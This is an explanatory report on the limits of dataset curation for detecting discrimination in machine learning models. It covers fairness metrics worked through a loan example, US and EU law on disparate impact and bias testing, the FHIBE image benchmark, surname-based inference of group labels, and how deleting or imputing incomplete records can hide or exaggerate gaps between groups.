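# Limits of dataset curation for detecting discriminatory behaviour in machine learning models

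## Fairness tests and the data they depend on

Lenders, employers and courts use machine learning models, which are rules that a computer derives from past examples, to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. The law restricts discrimination based on *protected attributes*, such as race, sex, age and disability. A model can discriminate by treating people worse because of one of these attributes, or by applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another.

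To look for discriminatory behaviour, a tester runs the model on a dataset of people and compares the results for different groups. *Curation* means all the choices that go into making that dataset, including how to collect, select, label, clean, filter and document the records. Careful curation removes many errors, but some biases survive it, and some kinds of curation make a biased model look fair.

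### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into categories. A lender's classifier sorts applicants into "approve" and "refuse" using *features*, the recorded facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. Most classifiers first compute a *score*, here an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, and then compare it with a cut-off, the *decision threshold*. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan and one who scores 0.48 does not.

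The best threshold for approving loans depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the lender. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the standard result that 0.5 is the best threshold when the score is the true probability of repayment and both mistakes cost the same. A lender that loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer should set a higher threshold, and will then refuse more people who would have repaid. Two lenders can therefore use the same score but show different gaps between groups because their thresholds differ.

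Developers obtain the score by *training* a model. They give a learning algorithm many past cases with recorded answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its scores fit those answers. These cases are the *training data*. A tester then examines the finished model on an *audit set*. This set should contain only cases that were not used in training, because a model can do well on its training cases just by fitting their quirks. The audit set also needs a *group label* for each person, which records their demographic group.

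Developers often collect one dataset, clean it once and split it at random into training and test sets. Any flaw in the collection or cleaning then affects both sets, so checking one against the other will not reveal it. Neither set necessarily resembles the people the model will be used on. Another chapter of the textbook, *Testing discrimination in practice*, warns that the population behind the training sample almost never matches the one on which the system makes decisions.

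Curating a loan dataset requires judgement about which branches and years to include, whether to define "repaid" as no payment more than 90 days late, how to merge duplicate files, and what to do about applicants with no recorded income. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) divides such work into refining existing data (cleaning, relabelling, reweighting) and extending it with new people, features or labels. Of the 41 primary studies it reviews that try to improve fairness through data, 35 refine data, six extend it, and none does both. Deck and colleagues suspect that refining is more common because collecting new data costs more and has less predictable benefits. However, refining a dataset cannot add people who were never recorded.

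### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the literature on fair machine learning has adopted its terms. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender asks women for a larger deposit than men with the same finances. It also includes using a proxy for the attribute, if the lender chose the proxy in order to discriminate. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that never mentions the attribute disproportionately burdens one group without a legitimate justification.

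The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in a 1971 employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (text from Teaching American History). The Court read the Civil Rights Act as forbidding "practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation". Under its test of business necessity, an employer may keep a requirement that excludes more of one group if it can show that the requirement relates to the job.

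So a difference in outcomes does not by itself establish discrimination. The textbook's *Introduction* describes a 2016 investigation of the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many US cities, the service covered less than half as large a share of Black residents as of White residents. Amazon answered that it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. That may well be true. A *disparity*, meaning a measured difference between groups, can arise without any intent to discriminate, and whether it amounts to discrimination depends on the justification and the harm.

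The legal position on lending shifted in 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's main argument in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) is that the employment and housing statutes contain language about effects, while the credit statute does not. The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear liability will start to consider protected attributes when they design their policies. Opponents point to the congressional reports behind the Act, which cite *Griggs* as a guide, and argue that lenders' growing use of AI makes the disparate-impact test more necessary.

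The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* reports that the rule took effect on 21 July and that a suit in the District of Columbia seeks to have it vacated. Two organisations filed another suit, in Massachusetts, on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Disparate-impact liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

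Disparate treatment and disparate impact require different tests. To test for disparate treatment, an experimenter changes the signal of group membership and keeps everything else the same. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. (Researchers call these experiments audit studies, which are unrelated to audit sets.) A test for disparate impact compares how each group fares, without changing anything about the people.

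### A worked example: two groups of loan applicants

Suppose an audit set holds 1,000 loan applicants from group A and 400 from group B. Each applicant has a recorded *outcome label*, here "creditworthy" or "not creditworthy", which the tester uses to mark the model's decision right or wrong. A *confusion matrix* counts the applicants with each combination of decision and label, and a fairness test needs one matrix for each group.

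Group A:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not creditworthy | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Group B:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Not creditworthy | 28 | 252 | 280 |
| Total | 124 | 276 | 400 |

The usual measures are all fractions of these counts. What distinguishes them is the denominator.

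| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 124/400 = 31% |
| True positive rate | creditworthy and approved ÷ all creditworthy | 450/500 = 90% | 96/120 = 80% |
| False positive rate | not creditworthy but approved ÷ all not creditworthy | 50/500 = 10% | 28/280 = 10% |
| Precision | creditworthy and approved ÷ all approved | 450/500 = 90% | 96/124 = 77% |
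| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 900/1,000 = 90% | 348/400 = 87% |

The most troubling difference is in the true positive rates. Among people who meet the lender's own standard for a loan, the model refuses one in ten in group A and one in five in group B.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this. The model gets 1,248 of 1,400 decisions right, which is 89%. Even accuracy by group differs by only three points, because it counts correct refusals as well as correct approvals, and correct refusals make up 252 of the 348 correct decisions in group B. A model that kept its decisions for group A and refused every applicant in group B would still be 84% accurate overall.

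"Positive" here means approval. Many credit models instead predict default, which makes default the positive result, and refusing a good customer is then a false positive rather than a false negative. *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion, so anyone comparing two audits should check which outcome counts as positive in each.

### Five definitions of equality between groups

A fairness metric compares one of these quantities across groups. Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant is creditworthy, R is the score and G is the group. P(A ∣ B) is the share of people meeting condition B for whom A is true.

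*Demographic parity* holds when the selection rates are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G = B)

The loan model fails demographic parity because it approves 50% of group A and 31% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.62, well below the 0.8 that a US rule of thumb uses as a warning line. Demographic parity is easy to compute because it needs no outcome labels, but ignoring outcomes also causes its weaknesses. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that it can pass a bad model and fail a perfect one. If the lender chose 200 people from group B by lottery, it would match group A's 50% approval rate while approving about 60 creditworthy applicants and 140 others. A model that made no mistakes would fail because it would approve 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

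*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares only people who have the favourable outcome label. It holds when the true positive rates are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = B)

In this version of the loan case, people who will pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The model also fails this test, because it approves 90% of those people in one group and 80% in the other.

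*Equalised odds* adds a second condition, equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G = B)

The loan model has a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but it fails equalised odds because its true positive rates differ. A model can also fail on both rates. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which one group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while both rates are 0.4 in the other group. A model that agrees with every outcome label always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. If the labels are right, this is an advantage over demographic parity, which such a model can fail.

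*Predictive parity* turns the condition around. It starts from the people the model approved and compares how many of them are creditworthy, which is precision:

P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G = B)

This is the natural question for the lender, since it concerns the loans on its books. Approved loans have a 90% chance of being good in group A and a 77% chance in group B, so the model fails this test too. A stricter version also compares refusals, where the groups nearly agree: 90% of refused applicants in group A are not creditworthy, and 91% in group B.

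*Group calibration* concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. It requires that for every score r and every group g,

P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, G = g) = r

Of the applicants who score 0.7, 70% should repay in group A and 70% in group B. The confusion matrices cannot show whether this holds, because they record decisions and not scores. Calibration by group is often the easiest of the five tests to satisfy. *Classification* reports that a model trained to predict income from US census data in three states, with no fairness constraint, produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. The chapter adds that this depends on whether the model can detect group membership, directly or through other features. Good calibration by group is therefore weak evidence that a developer took any care over fairness.

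Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, treat calibration within groups and equalised odds as two separate fundamental criteria. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such criteria cannot all hold for an imperfect predictor when the groups' underlying rates differ, as they do here (50% and 30%).

### The two jobs of curation

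Curation has two uses: it can improve a model, and it can make tests of the model trustworthy. Research has mostly aimed at better models. Deck and colleagues found that even among studies of data and fairness, most treat fairness metrics as secondary or check them in hindsight. A team can succeed at one use of curation without succeeding at the other, as the loan example shows.

Suppose the lender corrects thousands of faulty income entries in its training data, most of them for group A, which supplied most of its past customers. The retrained model approves 480 of group A's 500 creditworthy applicants, up from 450, and its decisions on all other applicants stay the same. Overall accuracy rises from 89% to 91%, so the curation succeeded by the standard most developers apply, but the gap in true positive rates between the groups widens from 10 points to 16.

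Cleaning the audit set can also hide a disparity while the original model stays the same. Suppose a routine rule drops applicants with incomplete employment histories, and this removes 12 of the 24 creditworthy people in group B whom the model refused, and nobody else. This pattern is exaggerated but plausible, since the gaps in their files may have lowered their scores. Group B's true positive rate is now 96 out of 108, or 89%, against 90% in group A, and accuracy for the group rises from 87% to 90%. The disparity almost disappears from the report, although the model would still refuse those 12 people.

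The deletion rule might have been sensible for the training data, where incomplete records can mislead a learning algorithm, but in the audit set it removes people the lender will still have to make decisions about. Even an error-free audit set would only measure the 10-point gap correctly, not reduce it.

### What every test takes on trust

All five metrics depend only on how decisions or scores, groups and outcomes occur together, and not on the features or the model's internal workings. Hardt and colleagues call such measures *oblivious*. In the loan example, the metrics based on decisions need only eight counts, four from each matrix. This helps outside testers, who often cannot see the model, but it also means that a mistake in the counts directly affects the result. Hardt and colleagues also proved that, even with correct counts, situations that call for different intuitive verdicts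 on fairness can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can tell them apart.

The counts depend first on who is in the data. The approval rate for group B covers only people who applied. Rouzer mentions lenders that avoid opening branches in Black communities or marketing to them. People whom a lender keeps away this way do not apply, and the approval rates among those who do could still be equal.

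The tester also has to accept the group labels, which determine which group's matrix each person is counted in. These labels are less reliable than they look in a spreadsheet. *Introduction* discusses a newspaper comparison of the racial make-up of US colleges between 1980 and 2015. The "multiracial" category appeared only in 2008, so some students who would earlier have ticked "Black" or "White" chose a different category, and part of any apparent trend may come from the change in the form.

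Outcome labels raise a harder problem. The example stipulates that 120 people in group B are creditworthy, but nobody can look that up. *Introduction* points out that creditworthiness is a construct that arose from the business of lending, not a property that people have or lack. A lender also normally sees repayment only from people it lent to, so the entries in the "Refused" column must be inferred. If that inference underrates group B, a model that repeats the error will look accurate, and the true positive rate will exclude the creditworthy people who were mislabelled.

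Last, somebody chooses which groups to compare, which metric to use, and whether to compare all applicants or only similar ones. Comparing only applicants with the same level of education can hide discrimination, even though it sounds fairer than comparing everyone. If the decision-maker discriminates through a needless educational requirement, as in a hiring case that *Classification* describes, holding education constant makes the discrimination disappear from the figures. Even with the eight counts fixed, the choice of metric can change how fair the system looks. The lender could truthfully announce that its false positive rate is 10% in both groups, and a critic could truthfully reply that it turns away creditworthy people from group B at twice the rate for group A. For this reason, *Testing discrimination in practice* warns against treating a passed test as a certificate that the system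 is fair.

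## Assembling a test set and recording who belongs to which group

Before a tester can fill in a confusion matrix for each group, someone has to choose the people in the audit set and record which group each of them belongs to. Either step can change the measured gap between groups even though the model stays the same.

### Choosing the people

The audit set should represent the people the model will make decisions about. For the lender, these are future applicants at every branch, so last year's files from its two largest cities would represent them poorly, even if every record were correct.

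The simplest method is to draw people at random, which gives each group roughly its share of the population. This works badly for small groups. If group C makes up 4% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 40 of them. Perhaps 12 of those are creditworthy, so changing the decision for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by about eight percentage points. The tester can instead *oversample* group C by drawing, for example, 400 of its members. The rates for group C remain valid if those members are picked at random, but any figure for all applicants, such as overall accuracy, must weight each group by its real share.

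Balancing the outcomes too, so that half of each group is creditworthy, would hide most of the disparity in selection rate and precision in the loan example. Group A is already half creditworthy. A balanced group B would hold 200 creditworthy applicants, of whom the model approves 80%, and 200 others, of whom it approves 10%. That makes 180 approvals, a selection rate of 45% instead of 31%, and a precision of 89% instead of 77%. The gap with group A shrinks from 19 points to five in selection rate and from 13 points to one in precision. The true and false positive rates stay the same, because each is calculated only from people with one outcome label. A tester who receives a balanced dataset should therefore rely on those two rates, or restore the real proportions before calculating selection rate and precision.

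### Recording the groups

A tester can compare only the groups that the dataset records. If it does not record disability, the tester cannot calculate a true positive rate for disabled applicants, and good results for race and sex are not evidence that the model treats disabled applicants fairly.

Group labels can come from the people themselves, from an annotator judging by a photograph or file, or from a statistical model. Image researchers have mostly relied on annotators. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 earlier image datasets used in fairness tests and found that only four mention consent. Most research in the field reuses pictures without self-reported demographics, so researchers have to guess race and gender from appearance.

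When Xiang and colleagues prepared several older datasets for comparison, they left out people whose gender, age or skin tone the annotators had marked as uncertain. This keeps uncertain labels out of the comparison, but a system in use will still have to process data about such people.

A person's own answer is usually the best record of which group they belong to, but some questions depend on which group others think they belong to. In the résumé experiment described earlier, employers saw only a name, so the relevant record was the race they inferred from it.

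### The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known early audit of image models, Buolamwini and Gebru compared the accuracy of commercial gender classifiers across *intersectional groups*, which are defined by two or more attributes together. Bias in facial recognition later became widely known, but for most other image tasks, testers still lacked public data from people who had agreed to its use.

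The most thorough attempt to supply it is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in *Nature* in November 2025. It holds 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Three data vendors recruited participants online and paid them to submit photographs of themselves, including old ones. Participants signed consent forms and can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money.

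They also reported their age, pronouns and ancestry, and picked their skin tone from six colour samples. Annotators added only what others can judge from the picture, such as head pose and the outlines of body parts. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony AI wanted to test fairness across cameras and surroundings as well as people, so the records also cover lighting and camera distance.

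Even careful labelling left some attributes uncertain. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Sony AI's specialists re-labelled a random sample of 500 images. Their labels matched the vendors' about 95% of the time for facial hairstyle, but only about half the time for the skin tone visible in the photograph.

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on eight tasks, including finding people and faces, marking facial features (face parsing), and verifying whether two photographs show the same person. The table gives some of the differences they found. All scores run from 0 to 1. The verification score is the share of genuine pairs the model accepts when its threshold lets through 0.1% of false pairs.

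| Task | Model | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face verification | FaceNet | he/him: 0.82 | she/her: 0.60 |
| Face verification | ArcFace | he/him: 0.98 | she/her: 0.87 |
| Face verification | CurricularFace | he/him: 0.99 | she/her: 0.97 |
| Face verification | ArcFace | darkest skin: 0.98 | lightest skin: 0.83 |
| Face detection | MTCNN | Asian ancestry: 0.71 | African ancestry: 0.64 |
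| Face parsing | DML CSR | aged 18–29: 0.83 | aged 60 and over: 0.79 |

The gap between groups depends heavily on the model. On the same photographs, the gap by pronoun in face verification is 22 points for FaceNet and two for CurricularFace. Another face detector, RetinaFace, scored 0.80 for both African and Asian ancestry. The result for the lightest skin tone contradicts the usual expectation, but it is uncertain because it comes from only 69 people.

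Xiang and colleagues used the detailed annotations to look for causes. They traced the verification gap to hairstyles, which varied more among people who use she/her pronouns, and suggested making models robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women. Face parsing was less accurate for older people largely because the model handled grey and white facial hair badly.

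Differences were largest for intersectional groups. Among people with he/him pronouns, MTCNN's median face-detection score was 38% lower for those over 60 with the second-darkest skin tone than for those aged 18 to 29 with the lightest. Intersectional groups are often too small to compare reliably. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone splits FHIBE into 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, and Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people.

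They also tested two models that connect images with text. CLIP gave a gender-neutral description to 69% of people who use he/him and 38% of those who use she/her. BLIP-2, asked what crime the person in a photograph had been convicted of, gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. These models date from 2021 and 2023, so the figures don't show how current systems behave.

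### What FHIBE cannot settle

Which group a model handles worse can depend on the curated dataset used to test it. Faster R-CNN, a model that finds people in images, scored 0.92 for the darkest skin tone in FHIBE and 0.88 for the lightest. In FACET, a dataset of 32,000 images with annotated skin tones, it scored 0.79 for the darkest and 0.81 for the lightest. When Xiang and colleagues kept only the FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone, so the difference seems to have come mainly from images in which part of the body was hidden.

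The same problem arises in comparisons between countries. Models that outline body parts did better on photographs from Angola than on those from Morocco. However, the Angolan photographs showed a median of 30 body landmarks, compared with 25 in the Moroccan ones, and the people in them stood closer to the camera. Xiang and colleagues conclude that such rankings may reflect differences in the photographs more than any bias in the models. Without annotations recording these differences, a tester could easily have reported discrimination by nationality.

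People who agree to take part also differ from the people a deployed system is used on. FHIBE's participants were adults who had passed a short English test and owned suitable photographs from a digital device released in 2011 or later. In the photographs, they tend to be centred and near the camera. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their images are less varied than those from the web, and think this probably helped models score better on FHIBE in many tasks. Models could show different gaps between groups on footage from a street camera, which includes children and half-hidden passers-by.

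FHIBE's proportions also do not match any particular market. About 45% of its images come from Africa, 4% from Europe and 6% from North America. This makes up for the scarcity of African images in other datasets, but a European company cannot use the overall score to predict its own error rate.

Paying people fairly also created an incentive for fraud. Vendors offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave people a reason to submit pictures of someone else. Sony AI removed 3,848 suspicious images, which disproportionately showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry. A manual search for 400 of the remaining participants then found pictures of 14 of them online. Xiang and colleagues removed those too, and estimate that about 3.5% of participants were suspicious at that stage.

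Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, most of which it later discarded, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and the data platform. Few organisations that need to test a model could afford to do the same for their own users.

The public version of FHIBE omits some attributes for good reasons. Participants could state whether they had a disability, but Sony AI releases only the totals, to protect participants' privacy. An outside tester therefore cannot use FHIBE to compare results for people with and without disabilities.

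Group categories also change from country to country. Sony AI recorded ancestry because the meaning of race depends on local history and politics, and because some countries, especially France, restrict the collection of racial data. But ancestry does not correspond exactly to the categories that a US lender or employer needs. Moroccans and Nigerians can both report African ancestry, while a Black American might choose Africa, the Americas or both. Skin tone is not a substitute either. Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them.

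### Inferring labels from surnames and addresses

Many organisations have no group labels for the people they make decisions about. US lenders generally may not require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes how a lack of responsible data has led some developers to skip the check entirely. Other testers estimate group membership from what they do know. (Deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs does not remove the need for a test, because other features can carry the same information.)

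The standard US method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and home address. It combines census figures by Bayes's rule:

P(group ∣ surname, address) ∝ P(group) × P(surname ∣ group) × P(address ∣ group)

Suppose group B makes up a fifth of the population, so the odds that a random person belongs to it are 1 to 4. An applicant's surname is three times as common in group B as in group A, and members of group B are twice as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by three and by two gives 6 to 4, or a 60% probability that the applicant belongs to group B.

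The multiplication assumes that surname and address are independent within each group. This can fail, for example when an immigrant community with distinctive surnames settles in one district.

The tester then has to use these probabilities to compare the groups. One way is to label each person whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds a threshold, and to drop everyone else. For example, an applicant might have a 0.6 probability of being in group B and a 0.4 probability of being in group A. With a threshold of 0.5, the tester labels the applicant B, and with a threshold of 0.8, the tester drops the applicant. Alternatively, the tester can count the applicant as 0.6 of a person in group B and 0.4 of a person in group A.

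The CFPB has used BISG in its investigations, including to support a $98 million fine against a large car lender. Critics objected that the method overstated disparities. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens.

### When wrong labels shrink a gap or exaggerate it

Labelling errors that have nothing to do with the outcome make a gap look smaller. Take the loan model's true positive rates of 90% and 80%, and suppose that 20% of the creditworthy applicants under each label really belong to the other group, and that the model approves them at their true group's rate. The tester then measures

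- group A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%
- group B: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 90% = 82%

so a true 10-point gap reads as 6. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups. A larger audit set does not help, since it only measures the wrong figure more precisely. If the tester can learn the error rates, for example by asking a random sample of applicants, dividing 6 by 0.6 recovers the true gap.

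Errors in labels inferred from addresses, however, usually depend on the outcome. Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. A tester who labels everyone by the local majority finds rates of 100% for group A and 0% for group B, a gap of 100 points.

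This happens because the 30 people from group B whom the tester mislabels are the ones who got loans. If the same share of wrong labels had been unrelated to approval, the tester would have measured the 40-point gap as 16 points.

The table adds two more cases with the same neighbourhoods. In the second case, also from Chen and colleagues, richer applicants are still approved more often, but the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood. In the third case, the lender ignores the neighbourhood and approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. All gaps are in percentage points.

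| What determines approval | True gap | Gap with one label per person | Gap with probabilities as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Neighbourhood, with group B favoured locally | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Group only | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Weighting measures the gap in approval rates correctly when neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. It understates the gap when people in group A are approved more often than their neighbours in group B. The third case is the most worrying, because the lender treats otherwise similar neighbours differently and both methods miss most of that difference.

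Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The records include self-reported race, so the true gaps were known. When the researchers inferred race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, single labels exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 worsened the exaggeration and increased the share of unlabelled applicants from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is safer, because the smaller error came from two opposite biases that happened to offset each other.

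The true value lay between the two estimates for these mortgages, but the third case in the table shows that it does not always do so. Checking the inferred labels against self-reports from even a modest random sample would be more informative than reporting both estimates.

A tester can also estimate how many members of a group a set of people contains without deciding which people belong to it. This is called *quantification*, and *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies it to fairness tests. If a tester estimates that group B makes up 20% of 500 approved applicants and 40% of 500 refused ones, then group B has an estimated 100 approvals and 200 refusals, a selection rate of 33%. The result still depends on the accuracy of the two estimated shares.

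### What EU law allows

EU data protection law restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, which limits the labels a tester can hold. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, made an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems when they strictly needed such data to detect and correct bias.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened that exception. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new Article 4a, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" for this purpose, with safeguards for people's rights.

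Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems (*deployers*), and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these groups, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Commission had proposed only that it be "necessary". The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies recommended the stricter standard in January 2026, which Parliament and the Council then adopted.

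A separate proposal to change the General Data Protection Regulation itself is not yet law. Member states agreed on their negotiating position only in October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

Article 4a permits bias testing with sensitive data but does not require it. The AI Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems include checking for bias, but the Omnibus postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, reports a delay of 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028.

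## Cleaning records without hiding a disparity

After the tester has chosen the people and recorded their groups, the files still contain blanks, typing errors, duplicates and doubtful labels. *Cleaning* is the part of curation in which the tester finds faulty records and repairs or removes them. In the first loan example, deleting a few incomplete records from the audit set almost hid a disparity. Other cleaning operations can also widen or narrow the measured gap.

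### Deleting incomplete records

The simplest way to deal with a missing value is to delete the whole record. Many statistics packages do this by default.

Suppose a lender's audit set contains 200 creditworthy applicants from group B. Of these, 80 have a gap in their records, such as a missing employment date, and the model approves them less often than the other 120. Group A's records are all complete, and its true positive rate is 90%.

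| Creditworthy applicants in group B | Approved | Refused | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 108 | 12 | 90% |
| Incomplete records | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| All | 156 | 44 | 78% |

The true gap between the groups is 12 points. If the tester deletes the incomplete records, both groups have a rate of 90% and the measured gap is zero, although the model still refuses the 32 people left out of the test.

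The error in a group's rate equals the share of its people whose records are deleted, multiplied by the difference between the rates of those kept and those deleted. Here that is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. Deletion does not change the rate if people with incomplete records fare the same as the rest of their group. If they fare better, deletion makes the group look worse off than it is.

Deleting incomplete records can therefore also enlarge a gap. In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) compared how often different groups had the favourable recorded outcome, such as a high income. They used three public datasets, on census incomes, reoffending in Florida and survival on the Titanic, with two protected attributes in each. In all six comparisons, the gap was smaller among incomplete records than among complete ones. In the census data, men were 20 percentage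 points more likely than women to earn over $50,000 among complete records, and 11 points more likely among incomplete ones. Deleting the incomplete records enlarged the overall gap in five of the six comparisons, though always by less than one point.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that incomplete records are usually fairer. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, suggest this may be because the incomplete records contain more people from both groups with unfavourable outcomes. If 4% of one group and 8% of the other have high incomes, the gap is only four percentage points, even though one rate is double the other. The comparison also uses recorded outcomes, so it does not show how a model treats people with incomplete records.

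A tester may delete people with incomplete records without deciding to. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues checked the common fairness toolkits in 2019 and found that two, AIF360 and Fairness-Comparison, dropped incomplete rows.

### Correcting for deletion with weights

Sometimes a tester has only the complete records, because someone else has already deleted the others. Whether the tester can correct for this depends on why the values were missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms:

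- *Missing completely at random*: the gaps have nothing to do with the people, as when a scanner skips random pages.
- *Missing at random*: despite the name, the gaps follow a pattern, but one that depends only on information in the dataset. For example, newer branches may ask for fewer documents, and the dataset records the branch.
- *Missing not at random*: the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when people with low incomes leave the income box empty.

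A statistical test can show that values are not missing completely at random, and it did for all three datasets that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used. But no test can distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random", because that would require the missing values themselves.

Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, studied a correction that gives complete records more weight when similar records are often incomplete. Suppose that in the example above, the model approves every creditworthy member of group B who has lived at the same address for two years, and half of those who moved more recently. Complete records exist for 96 of the 112 long-term residents but only 24 of the 88 recent movers. The correction therefore counts each long-term resident in the cleaned data as 112/96 = 1.17 people, and each recent mover as 88/24 = 3.67. The weighted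 approvals total 112 + 44 = 156 out of 200, which is the true rate of 78%.

This works because the dataset records how long people have lived at their address, and because the tester knows how many records of each kind were incomplete. Zhang and Long tested what happens otherwise by deleting values from records of Florida defendants and estimating the difference in a model's accuracy between men and women. Without weights, the estimate was off by an average of 1.2 points when values were missing completely at random, 1.5 points when the gaps depended on recorded features, and 5.3 points when they depended on the missing values. Weights from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, only reduced this last error to 5.1 points. Badly estimated weights can also make the error much larger. When the gaps depended on recorded features, weights from a support vector machine, another common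 type of model, produced an average error of 46 points.

However good the weights are, they estimate how the model would treat people if their records had been complete, whereas a lender has to decide on the file it has. If the lender's system penalises applicants for a missing employment date, testing it on complete records will not reveal the penalty. A tester who still has access to the incomplete records should run the model on them.

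### Filling in missing values

Most models need a value in every field, so running them on incomplete records requires *imputation*, or replacing a missing value with an estimate. The estimate may be the average or most common value in the field, a value copied from similar records, or a prediction from the person's other features. For categorical fields such as occupation, a "dummy" value can stand for "unknown".

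Imputation can also change a gap. Suppose the average income is $60,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B, and group A supplies 80% of the records, so the overall average is $56,000. Filling every blank with the overall average overstates the missing income of a typical group B applicant by $16,000 and understates that of a typical group A applicant by $4,000. The model will probably approve more applicants from group B, and the gap will shrink. Using each group's own average avoids this, but then the filled-in income depends directly on a protected attribute.

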